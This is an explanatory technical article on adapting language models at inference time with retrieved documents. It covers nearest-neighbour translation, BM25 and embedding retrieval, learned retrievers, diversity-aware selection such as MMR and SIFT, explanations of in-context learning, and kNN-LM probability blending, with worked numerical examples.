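# Retrieving Similar Training Documents at Inference Time to Adapt Language Models

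## What is adaptation by retrieved training documents?

Adaptation by retrieved training documents fits a language model to a subject, style or manner of responding at the time of use, without the need to retrain it for that purpose. A search component finds texts in a stored collection that resemble the user's input, and these texts influence the model's output.

In *Chunk-based Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, Martins, Marinho and Martins (2022) used a German–English system that had won a news translation competition to translate sentences from medicine leaflets. One was "Informieren Sie Ihren Arzt, wenn sich bei Ihnen ein Hautausschlag entwickelt". A literal translation would start with "Inform your doctor", which is understandable but not how English leaflets usually put it. The published translation is "Tell your doctor if you develop a rash." While translating, the system searched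 a collection of existing leaflet translations. At the start of the sentence, it found openings such as "Tell your doctor if you have diabetes". After it had written "if you", it found continuations such as "develop a rash" and "get a skin rash". It then raised the probability of the words in those fragments.

Medicine has plenty of material for such a collection. *Neural-based machine translation for medical text domain* (2015) describes one drawn from European Medicines Agency documents, with roughly 1,500 documents per language and translations into 22 official EU languages.

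### Basic terms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The leaflet system splits "Tell" into the tokens "T" and "ell", and "rash" into "ra" and "sh". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The weights are the numbers in the model used to compute these probabilities. The news translator has 269 million weights, and large language models have billions.

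Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which developers set the model's weights by having it predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set. A base model has only been pre-trained, and it continues whatever text it receives. A chat model has also been fine-tuned, usually on instructions paired with good responses, so it answers a request where a base model might add more text of the same sort. Retrieved documents placed before a base model's input set the pattern for what follows. With a chat model, the output also depends on the style it learned in fine-tuning.

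A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Retrieved documents use up part of this window when they are added to the prompt, the text the model receives at the time of use. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, used a window of 1,024 tokens and cut tokens from the beginning of the input when the input and a retrieved passage were together too long. Windows have grown since, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, point out that window size can still be a problem when the stored examples are long.

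### The general scheme

Let x be the user's input and D the datastore, meaning the searchable collection of documents or examples. The retriever R scores the stored documents against x, usually by some measure of similarity, and returns the best matches, R(x, D). The system then draws its output y from a distribution that depends on both the input and the matches:

y ~ p( · | x, R(x, D) )

A model without retrieval is the special case in which R returns nothing. Ram and colleagues formulate the scheme one token at a time, with each search depending on all the text so far, so a system can search again as its output grows. The leaflet translator searches several times within a sentence. D is typically far larger than R(x, D). For example, the medical datastore in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) holds 234,352 sentence pairs,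 and three of them go into the prompt for each sentence translated.

The formula does not specify which of three places the retrieved documents act in. The system can put them in the prompt and rely on in-context learning, which is a model's ability to follow a pattern from examples in its prompt. It can instead leave the prompt and weights alone and, after the model has computed its next-token probabilities, mix them with those suggested by similar stored passages. This is nearest-neighbour blending, the method the leaflet translator uses. Or it can temporarily change the weights by fine-tuning on the retrieved documents, which is called test-time training. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes in-context learning, which changes the model's input, from fine-tuning, which changes the model itself.

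*Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation for the case in which the weights never change. It writes the prediction as f(x, T(x, D)), where f is the frozen model, T is the retriever and D is the datastore. The paper also points out that once D is fixed, the system is a single classifier whose training data is in effect the entire datastore, even though it uses only a few documents for any one input. Replacing the datastore therefore produces a different classifier with the same weights, so predicting how the system will respond requires knowing what is in D.

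"Without retraining" means that the weights are the same after an input as they were before it. Prompting and blending never change the weights. Test-time training changes them for only one input, and Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, restore the original values before the next input arrives. Ordinary fine-tuning on leaflets would affect how the model handles every later input, including those unrelated to medicine.

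There are also practical reasons to avoid retraining. Li and colleagues describe the older way of adapting translation systems, continued training on texts from the new domain, as resource-intensive. (A domain is a body of text that shares subject, vocabulary and style.) Luo and colleagues add that many users have no access to the model's weights or lack the computing power to adjust them. Retrieval shifts much of the computation from training to the moment of use. Martins and colleagues report that the standard form of nearest-neighbour translation is around eight times slower than the plain model. Their version, which retrieves several tokens at once, is about half as fast as the plain model.

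### What counts as a training document

In the narrowest sense, "training documents" are texts on which developers have already trained the model. Retrieving these texts again at inference time still helps. Hardt and Sun built a datastore from the Pile, a collection of 210 million text sequences, and found that retrieving from it improved the predictions of GPT-Neo, a model already trained on the Pile. Ram and colleagues also report improvements for the LLaMA models, whose training data included Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt reduced the 7-billion-weight model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 9.9 to 8.8. The datastore excluded the test articles, so the model could not copy them. The 33-billion-weight model improved much less, from 6.3 to 6.1.

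Limited capacity is one plausible explanation for why this adaptation helps. A model with fixed weights has to handle every possible input, and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) argues that being good at all of them limits how good it can be at any one. Retrieved text can partly make up for this, because the model then only needs to do well on the input it has received.

The gains are larger when the text is new to the model. Hardt and Sun also tested GPT-2, whose training data included text similar to the Pile's web pages but not the Pile's program code. Their measure of prediction error fell by more than 60% on code and by less on web pages. Near-copies may explain some of their overall results, because about 4% of the random test sequences they examined had an almost exact match in the datastore.

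A second meaning is data assembled for fine-tuning but never used to fine-tune this particular model. Li and colleagues built their datastore from the training portion of a standard translation dataset. Earlier researchers would have trained on this data, but Li and colleagues searched it instead. In practice, such data can be hard to distinguish from pre-training text. The dataset is freely available online, and Li and colleagues did not check whether the pre-training data of the two models they used, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma-2, included it. They note that the retrieved examples improved the translations, which suggests that the models had not memorised the sentence pairs.

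Finally, the datastore may be a user's own archive that no one has trained a model on, such as a company's past correspondence or a translator's earlier work (a translation memory). Such an archive can grow while the system is in use. Martins and colleagues tested this with legal texts, adding examples to the datastore as the work went on. Adding them took far less time than repeatedly fine-tuning the model, and the translations scored higher on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, although translation was slower. A developer could have trained on any of the texts described in this section, but the system consults them at the moment of use instead.

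### Documents as facts and documents as examples

Most retrieval systems fetch documents for the facts in them, an approach commonly called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Ram and colleagues illustrate it with the unfinished sentence "World Cup 2022 was the last with 32 teams, before the increase to". The retriever finds a sentence stating that the 2026 tournament will expand to 48 teams, and the model continues with "48". Any other document containing that fact would have worked equally well, however it was written.

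The leaflet sentence about diabetes is useful because it shows how leaflets phrase an instruction to see the doctor, even though it contains no information about rashes. Retrieval for adaptation uses documents as examples of how to respond. A convenient form for these examples is the demonstration, a stored input paired with its desired output. Luo and colleagues describe the usual prompt as several inputs, each followed by its answer, and then the user's input with the answer left blank. Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction between the two literatures. They describe RAG as enriching a model with external knowledge, while their own subject is retrieving input–output pairs that resemble the query.

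Li and colleagues tried to measure how much retrieved sentence pairs help translation as examples and how much they help by supplying information. They used a language model to pick out the technical terms in each pair, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro translate with the terms alone and, separately, with the same pairs after masking the terms. The full pairs had raised translation quality by 2.9 points on legal texts and 2.0 points on medical texts, as measured by COMET, an automatic score that tracks human judgement fairly well. Terms alone accounted for only 0.8 and 0.5 of those points. Li and colleagues attribute about 65% of the gain to style, by which they mean everything in the pairs other than terminology. So the documents served mainly as examples of how to write, and the system adapted more to the house style of particular publications than to law or medicine. This is fairly direct evidence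 that a retrieved document can be valuable for its form, though the result comes from one language pair and one dataset, and depends on the language model having found the terms correctly.

The distinction is less clear than these cases suggest. A single document often serves both purposes. The fragment "develop a rash", for example, supplies both the right noun and the right phrasing. Common measures of success don't separate the two either. Perplexity counts every token, whether it carries a fact or only phrasing. Ram and colleagues measured perplexity on five collections, and for four of them the datastore was the training portion of the same collection, so legal texts, for instance, helped to predict other legal texts. They present their method mainly as a way to give models outside knowledge, but some of the improvement could well have come from shared wording and format. Zhu and colleagues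 present their analysis of demonstrations as a contribution to the theory of RAG.

A document's purpose also doesn't determine whether it is used in the prompt or to update the model's weights. Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how old the basketball player Michael Jordan is and how many children he has. The useful documents are factual, one giving his age and another the number of children, but their method briefly fine-tunes the model on such documents and leaves the prompt unchanged.

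### Local learning

Consulting similar cases only when a new one arrives is a much older idea than language models. Statisticians were predicting from nearest neighbours in the 1950s, and by the 1970s they were fitting small models to the data around each query. Moore called such methods "lazy" and "local", because they do no fitting until a query arrives and then use only the data near it. The closest precedent for the present technique is Bottou and Vapnik's *Local Learning Algorithms* (1992). They started with a neural network that could already recognise handwritten digits. For each new image, they found the most similar training images by comparing pixels, then retrained the network's last layer on those before classifying the new one. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls an error rate of 3.3% on a standard benchmark, better than any earlier system, but admits that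 the algorithm was "quite slow". Hardt and Sun apply the same method to language models but adjust the whole network, which is practical because each retrieved text needs only one training step. Hübotter and colleagues include in-context learning and RAG in this tradition, because they also adapt the model's predictions to a single input.

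## How are the documents chosen?

Bottou and Vapnik could compare two images pixel by pixel. Texts are harder to compare because two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing a word. Most retrievers either count shared words or convert each text into a vector and measure the distance between the vectors.

### Word overlap

BM25 (short for "best matching") is the usual formula for word overlap. It rests on a theory of search that Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others developed in the 1970s and 1980s. For each word u in the input x, the formula gives a stored document d a score, and the document's total is the sum of these scores. *Asymmetric Speculative Decoding* (2026) uses this version to pick programming examples:

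BM25(x, d) = Σ IDF(u) · f(u) (k₁ + 1) / [ f(u) + k₁ (1 − b + b |d| / L) ]

IDF(u) = log [ 1 + (M − n(u) + 0.5) / (n(u) + 0.5) ]

Here f(u) is the number of times u occurs in d, |d| is the length of d, and L is the average document length. M is the number of stored documents, and n(u) is how many of them contain u.

The inverse document frequency (IDF) term gives rare words more weight. In a datastore of 1,000 documents, a word found in only one has a weight of about 6.5, and a word found in 900 has a weight of about 0.1. Each repetition of a word raises the score by less than the one before. With k₁ = 1.5 and a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, two occurrences multiply it by 1.43, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.5. The setting b determines how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents, which match more query words by chance. Common values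 are 1.2 to 2 for k₁ and 0.5 to 0.8 for b.

BM25 needs no training, but Luo and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for meaning or sentence structure, and that developers can't fine-tune it for a particular task.

### Embedding search

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from a text. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Hübotter and colleagues use an encoder with 355 million weights that turns each text into 1,024 numbers. The system embeds the whole datastore in advance, so when an input arrives, it only has to embed that input and look for the nearest stored embeddings.

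Two measures of nearness are common. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, and equals a·b / (|a||b|). Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance |a − b|. If all embeddings have length 1, then |a − b|² = 2 − 2cos(a, b), so both measures rank the documents in the same order.

Word overlap and embeddings can rank documents very differently. Suppose the input is "Call your doctor about a rash" and the datastore holds only the three sentences below. The BM25 scores are calculated with the formula, but the cosines are invented to show what an encoder trained on meaning might give.

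| Stored sentence | Shared words | BM25 | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call your bank about a refund | call, your, about, a | 2.39 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A rash decision cost him dearly | a, rash | 1.45 | 0.17 | 1.29 |
| Tell your physician about skin redness | your, about | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

All three sentences have six words and none repeats a word, so each BM25 score is the sum of the weights of the words shared with the input. BM25 ranks the bank sentence first and the physician sentence last, while the embeddings rank the physician sentence first. The rash decision scores above the physician in BM25 because BM25 matches the word "rash" regardless of its sense. The bank sentence still has some use to a system that retrieves documents as examples of how to write, since it has exactly the same sentence pattern as the input.

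Benchmarks show the same split. In *CoRA-Bench* (2026), BM25 recovered supporting facts from long texts best when the question and passage used the same words. On a test with little shared wording, embedding search found the right passage 91% of the time, compared with 47% for BM25. *Effective Dense Retrieval using Only In-Context Examples* (Jedidi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared retrievers on ten collections by the share of relevant documents among the first hundred results. BM25 averaged 50% and the best trained encoder 65%, but BM25 beat every other method on a collection of tweets. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested both approaches on four Indian government documents. BM25 did better on two and embeddings on the other two, so the paper recommends testing both approaches on each document.

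The difference between BM25 and encoders has been smaller for picking demonstrations than in these tests of finding information. In 2023, Wang, Yang and Wei compared methods on 30 tasks. The language model averaged 61.3 with examples from BM25, 61.4 and 62.1 with examples from two ready-made encoders, and 57.9 with random examples.

### Retrievers trained on the model's feedback

Similar examples do not always help the model. *Asymmetric Speculative Decoding* tests this on a small set of 16 programming prompts, using a draft model that guesses the next tokens and a larger model that accepts or rejects them. With no example, the larger model accepted 76.2% of the guesses. Adding the example ranked highest by BM25, which scores word overlap, lowered this to 73.5%. The best available example, picked with knowledge of the right output, raised it to 81.3%, so the collection contained useful examples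 but word overlap was a poor way to find them.

A retriever can instead learn which examples help. Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*, trained one called LLM-R. They started with training questions whose answers they knew. For each question x with answer y, BM25 fetched a set of candidate demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ). A frozen language model, LLaMA-7B, then scored each candidate by how probable the right answer became with that candidate in the prompt:

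score(i) = log p(y | x, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Scoring candidates this way is too slow to do for every user, and it requires the answer, which is unknown at the time of use. Wang and colleagues therefore trained two models to replace it. They first trained a reward model, a network that reads the question, its answer and a candidate together, to give higher scores to candidates from the top of the ranking than to those from the bottom. They then used distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate a slower one, to teach an ordinary encoder to reproduce the reward model's scores. The encoder embeds the question and the candidates separately, and it is the only model that runs at the time of use. It can also fetch better candidates than BM25 did, so the whole procedure can be repeated with those candidates.

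The datastore combined the tasks' training sets, about 6.3 million examples, and each prompt included eight of them. The 30 tasks ranged from judging the sentiment of tweets to summarising news. LLaMA-7B averaged 44.9 without examples, 62.1 with examples from the better of the two ready-made encoders, and 66.5 with examples from LLM-R after two rounds of training. More than half of LLM-R's 4.4-point lead over that encoder came from the five natural language inference tasks, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Tasks that depend on knowledge or complex reasoning mostly gained much less. On four tasks that Wang and colleagues had left out of training, LLM-R averaged 81.7, compared with 76.3 for the best alternative, although similar tasks had been in the training data.

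LLM-R's advantage over BM25 shrank with stronger models, from 7.4 points with GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) to 4.2 with LLaMA-13B and 0.4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models need better examples. All of these models are old now, and if the trend continued, a specially trained retriever would have little advantage over BM25 with a current model.

Later methods try to make the scoring cheaper or to choose the examples as a group. *Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models* (2026) describes one from 2025, GRADCE, which avoids running the model on every candidate. It runs the model once on a set of validation questions with a randomly chosen example, the anchor a, and records the prediction error and its gradient g, which shows how the error would change if the example's embedding changed. It then estimates the error for any other candidate c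 from the embeddings e alone:

error(c) ≈ error(a) + g · (e_c − e_a)

The candidates with the lowest estimates go into the prompt. The approximation is linear, so it should be least reliable for candidates far from the anchor.

*Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) also uses distillation, training a fast student model to predict the usefulness scores of a slower method, JEV. The student then scores combinations of examples. The search starts with an empty prompt, adds one example at a time and keeps the most promising sets. Scoring combinations addresses a weakness that Wang and colleagues acknowledged in LLM-R, which scores each example as if it were the only one in the prompt.

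### Why the closest documents can be a poor set

Documents that are close to the input are often close to one another. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, give an example from a question-answering benchmark. One question requires two encyclopaedia articles, "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". The five nearest articles were the Birthday Honours for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927, so "George V" was not among them.

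Retrieving extra copies of a document does little to improve a model's answers. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) asked models about fictional events, so that the answers could only come from the documents. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 72.6% of the questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it, and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five documents about the same fact from different genres, such as news and blogs, it answered 87.8% correctly. Ross and colleagues attribute this gain to diversity, but much of it may come from having at least one clear document. Each mixed set included an encyclopaedia article, and on a similar set of questions the model scored 84.6% with one such article alone.

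There are several ways to pick a more varied set. Luo and colleagues describe systems that sort the datastore into clusters and take the best match from each, and others that search again after every pick, using the examples chosen so far as part of the query. The most common method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It adds documents one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of

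λ · sim(x, d) − (1 − λ) · (highest similarity between d and any document already chosen)

With λ = 1 this is plain nearest-neighbour search. Lower values favour variety.

Selecting for variety can bring in irrelevant documents, since irrelevance is one way a document can differ from the others. On a clean collection, Brouillette and colleagues found that the five nearest neighbours included 79% of the articles needed for a question, while MMR with λ = 0.5 found 59%. They then added near-duplicates, made by shuffling the sentences of existing passages. At the highest level of duplication, nearest neighbours fell to 53%, while the best version of MMR found 75%. MMR became the better choice once somewhere between 0.12% and 0.3% of all candidate pairs were near-duplicates, though the experiment was designed to make the copies crowd the top of the ranking.

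Brouillette and colleagues therefore propose switching to a diversifying method only when needed. Their rule computes an effective number of distinct documents among the k nearest neighbours, which is 1 if they are all copies and k if they are all unrelated. If this number is lower than the number of separate pieces of evidence the question requires, the system diversifies. In their tests, the rule scored within 0.7 points of nearest-neighbour retrieval on the cleanest collections and close to MMR on the others. However, they took the required number from the benchmark's annotations, and a real system would have to estimate it. It is also unclear what the number would be for demonstrations, which show a model how to respond rather than supply pieces of an answer.

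Redundancy can do harm there too. On SQuAD, a reading test in which many questions refer to the same passage, LLM-R did worse than random selection. Wang and colleagues found that many of the examples it selected came from a single passage, which they think may explain the result.

### SIFT

SIFT, the method of Hübotter and colleagues, puts relevance and variety into a single quantity. They designed it for test-time training, but the selection uses only embeddings and comes before any training. It asks how uncertain the model's response to the prompt x* would still be after learning from a chosen set of documents X:

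σ²_X(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k_Xᵀ (K_X + λ′I)⁻¹ k_X

k(a, b) is the inner product of two embeddings, which equals their cosine when both have length 1. The vector k_X lists the similarity of each chosen document to the prompt, and the matrix K_X lists the similarities of the chosen documents to one another. I is the identity matrix, and λ′ is a small positive setting. The uncertainty σ² starts at 1, before any documents are chosen. When λ′ is small, σ² is roughly the part of the prompt's embedding that no weighted combination of the chosen documents' embeddings can reproduce.

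The selection works as follows:

1. Retrieve the 200 nearest neighbours of the prompt.
2. For each of them, compute what σ² would be if it joined the documents already chosen.
3. Add the one that gives the lowest σ².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 documents. The same document may be chosen more than once.

To see how the formula treats duplicates, suppose the question about Michael Jordan's age and number of children is embedded in two dimensions, one for each topic. The prompt is (0.8, 0.6). Two identical documents at (1, 0) give his age, and one at (0, 1) gives the number of children. The cosines with the prompt are 0.8 for the age documents and 0.6 for the other, so a nearest-neighbour search for two documents returns the age twice. With λ′ = 0.01, SIFT also picks an age document first, which lowers σ² from 1 to 0.366. Adding its duplicate would only lower σ² to 0.363, while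 adding the document about the children lowers it to 0.010, so SIFT picks the latter. With λ′ = 10, it would pick the duplicate instead. Larger values of λ′ give more weight to relevance, and as λ′ grows without limit, SIFT picks the nearest neighbour repeatedly.

The theory behind the formula assumes that the right next-token scores are a linear function of the embeddings. Under that assumption, Hübotter and colleagues prove that with high probability the gap between the predicted and the true probabilities is at most σ times a factor that grows slowly with the number of documents. They also prove that SIFT reduces σ² to the lowest level the datastore allows, and that nearest-neighbour search has no such guarantee. Real language models are not linear in this way, so the experimental evidence matters more.

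Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 50 texts from the Pile for each test sequence and measured its prediction error in bits per byte. Training on the nearest neighbours reduced the error to 78.3% of the original model's, and training on texts chosen by SIFT reduced it to 73.5%. Training 50 times on the single nearest text raised it to 133.3%, which was worse than no adaptation. The gains varied widely between kinds of text. On grant applications, SIFT reached 53.8% and nearest neighbours 84.9%, though the sample was small. On court opinions, there was no difference between the two methods. Selecting from 1,000 candidates with SIFT took under 5% more computation than a nearest-neighbour search.

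The uncertainty can also determine how long to continue. A greeting such as "Hello" needs no adaptation, and some prompts have nothing useful in the datastore. Across test prompts, σ after n steps correlated with the model's remaining error at about 0.4, a moderate relationship. Hübotter and colleagues use 1/σ as an estimate of the improvement so far and stop before step n if

σ_n > 1 / (αn)

where α sets the price of computation. With α = 0.1, for instance, the system goes on to step 20 only if σ has fallen to 0.5 or less. In their experiments, the improvement was then proportional to the computation spent.

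### Passages, order and copies

Every system has to define what counts as one document. Long documents use up the context window and mix relevant with irrelevant text, so developers usually cut them into passages. They often let the passages overlap so that a cut doesn't split a thought in two, but this creates near-duplicates. Brouillette and colleagues cut texts into 60-word passages and compared nearest-neighbour retrieval with a diversifying method on questions that require two to four documents. The diversifying method found 2 percentage points more of the required evidence than nearest-neighbour retrieval when passages didn't overlap, and 13 points more when each passage shared three quarters of its words with the next. Units can also be much smaller, like the fragments of a few tokens in the leaflet translator. For demonstrations, the natural unit is the whole input–output pair, but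 the retriever doesn't have to compare all of it. *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (2026) embeds only the inputs, while LLM-R embeds each stored input together with its output.

The order of examples in the prompt can greatly affect the results. Luo and colleagues cite experiments in which reordering the same examples moved results between near-random and state-of-the-art, and others in which models tended to give answers that appeared near the end of the prompt. They also report that models are less sensitive to order when the examples are retrieved for the input. Researchers have not agreed on a rule for ordering examples. *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* places the best match first, whereas *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* gives later positions more weight when it scores a combination, so the last of three examples carries half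 the weight. In test-time training, order refers to the sequence of training steps, and Hübotter and colleagues train on the most relevant text first and the least relevant last.

Exact copies of a test question are also a problem in experiments, because a copy stored with its answer gives the answer away, and the score then doesn't measure adaptation. In everyday use, a stored copy of the user's question with its approved answer is the best possible match. The risk in experiments is greatest when the questions come from the datastore itself. Wang and colleagues trained LLM-R on such questions, so they removed each question from its own search results. *Asymmetric Speculative Decoding* does the same. Jedidi and colleagues, who put examples in the encoder's prompt, replaced any example that contained the test question or document being embedded.

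Software can find exact copies with little computation by hashing, which gives identical texts the same short fingerprint. Hashing misses reworded copies because their fingerprints differ. Wang and colleagues found that some test questions in Natural Questions, a widely used benchmark, were paraphrases of training questions in their datastore. They kept the benchmark anyway, and it was the only one of their knowledge-heavy tasks on which LLM-R made a large difference.

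## How can documents change the output while the weights stay fixed?

Prompting and nearest-neighbour blending both leave the model's weights alone, but they change the output in different ways.

### Documents in the prompt

The simplest method is to paste the documents in front of the user's input. For K demonstrations d₁ to d_K, *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) writes the result as

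ŷ ~ p( · | d₁, d₂, …, d_K, x)

The model continues this longer text as it would any other. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with GPT-3. The prompt has the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", and the model's most probable next word is "Polish". On its own, "Marie Curie was" could just as well continue with "born" or "a physicist". The two demonstrations show that a nationality should follow, though they contain no information about Curie.

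Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with many attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head scores the earlier tokens and passes on information mainly from those with the highest scores. The weights fix the scoring rule, but the scores also depend on the text, so different documents in the prompt lead to different calculations for the tokens that follow, which can change the output.

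### Why a frozen model follows its examples

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning as task inference. Documents in the pre-training data are consistent: a Wikipedia biography, for instance, typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next token well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. For a finite list of concepts, the model's prediction is

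p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

with the sum running over the concepts. Each demonstration makes some concepts more probable and others less. Suppose the odds of the right concept against its only rival start at 1 to 100, and each demonstration is four times as probable under the right one. After three demonstrations the odds are still below even, at 64 to 100. After four they are 256 to 100, and after six about 41 to 1. The output can therefore change quite suddenly as examples accumulate.

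A prompt made of separate examples differs from ordinary text, since a biography would not jump from "German" at the end of one example to "Mahatma Gandhi" at the start of the next. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the odd transitions obscure. The proof assumes that the pre-training text comes from a simple statistical process and that the model has learned it perfectly, neither of which is true of real text and real models.

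*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar formula on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no questions in the prompt. In this version, each further example adds a little less evidence than the one before. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula therefore describes the model's behaviour on these questions very well, though other internal processes could produce the same curve.

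Some of the best-known evidence for task inference comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones. Performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. Showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format mattered more than showing correct answers. In these tests, the examples seem mainly to have identified a task that the model could already do. The result may not carry over to translation, where the system needs the wording in the stored output.

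A second explanation is copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "The cat sat on the mat" appears earlier in the text and "The cat" appears again, these heads make "sat on the mat" more likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the mechanism with the sequence ABCAB. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it, so C is marked with B. At the final B, the induction head, in a later layer, attends to the token marked with B and raises the probability of C.

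Researchers have tested the role of induction heads by switching them off. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights learned to predict artificial token sequences from the context, but did no better than chance with their induction heads off. A 3-billion-weight model kept a little of its ability. Switching off the same number of other heads did little harm in any of the models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) instead gave models a dedicated copying component. In one test, these models developed 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15, which suggests that ordinary models use such heads mostly to copy. Both tests used highly repetitive artificial sequences, and the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

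*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a third explanation, based on gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure for training a network. Transformers trained on small regression problems can approximate gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, with each layer doing one step. Their weights stay the same, and the adjustment exists only in the numbers that pass from layer to layer. It is unclear how far this applies to models trained on ordinary text.

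The explanations are compatible, since task inference describes which outputs should result from a prompt and induction heads are some of the parts of the model that produce them. But they have different implications for retrieval. If the model mainly infers the task, any document of the right kind should help, and a few should be enough. If it mainly copies, the documents need to share wording with the answer, as the leaflet fragments do.

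### How much the prompt helps

Ram and colleagues call their method In-Context RALM, for "retrieval-augmented language model". The perplexity that they measured on their five collections is

PPL = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

where n is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. That is the same as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time.

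Every four tokens, the system searches with BM25, using the last 32 tokens of the text as the query. It places the best passage, about 100 words long, before the text, replacing the previous one. The table gives perplexities for the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2. The Wikipedia perplexities are per word and the rest are per token, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Text | 110 million weights | With retrieval | 1.5 billion weights | With retrieval |
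|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 37.5 | 29.6 | 20.0 | 16.6 |
| News | 21.3 | 16.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 |
| Scientific papers | 12.0 | 10.9 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 12.8 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Court opinions | 13.0 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |

For the small model, perplexity fell by 26% on court opinions and by 9% on scientific papers. Ram and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps as much as making the model two to three times larger. That is about right for the two middle sizes of GPT-2 but overstates the gain for the smallest, whose perplexity on scientific papers was 10.9 with retrieval, while a model three times its size reached 9.3 without it. The gain was much larger in the OPT family of models, where a model with 6.7 billion weights and retrieval matched one with 66 billion weights.

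Searching more often lowered perplexity further, because the query then stays close to the words the model is about to predict. It also takes more compute. Each new passage goes in front of all the text so far, so the model has to process that text again.

The system can also rerank the passages it retrieves. Ram and colleagues took the 16 best matches from BM25 and chose the one that would have best helped a model predict the 16 tokens just before the current point. Those tokens are already known, so the test needs no labeled data, and the smallest GPT-2 can run it for a larger one. This lowered the small model's perplexity on Wikipedia from 29.6 to 28.6. A separate network, trained on Wikipedia text to pick the most helpful passage, lowered it to 26.8.

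### Nearest-neighbour blending

The original version of blending is kNN-LM, short for "k-nearest-neighbour language model". In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) build the datastore by running the frozen model once over a text collection. At every position, they save the vector the model computed from the preceding text, together with the token that came next. A leaflet containing "Tell your doctor if you develop a rash" would produce an entry for each token, including one that pairs the vector for "Tell your doctor if you" with "develop".

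To predict the next token after a text x, the system does the following:

1. Run the model on x to get its usual probabilities, p_LM, and its vector for x.
2. Find the k stored vectors closest to that vector. Khandelwal and colleagues use k = 1,024.
3. Give each neighbour i, at distance dᵢ, a weight of exp(−dᵢ), and divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1.
4. For each token y, add up the weights of the neighbours that were followed by y. This gives p_kNN(y | x).
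5. Mix the two sets of probabilities:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the neighbours count.

Suppose the text so far is "High doses can damage the" and the search returns three neighbours. Two are at distance 1 and were followed by "liver". The third is at distance 2 and was followed by "heart". Their weights before division are e⁻¹ = 0.368, 0.368 and e⁻² = 0.135, which sum to 0.871. "Liver" therefore gets 0.736 / 0.871 = 0.84, and "heart" gets 0.16. If the model gave "liver" a probability of 0.10 and λ is 0.25, the new probability is

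0.25 × 0.84 + 0.75 × 0.10 ≈ 0.29

Tokens that follow none of the neighbours lose a quarter of their probability. If "kidneys" was the model's most likely token at 0.40, it falls to 0.30 and remains slightly ahead. With λ = 0.65, "liver" would rise to 0.58 and "kidneys" would fall to 0.14.

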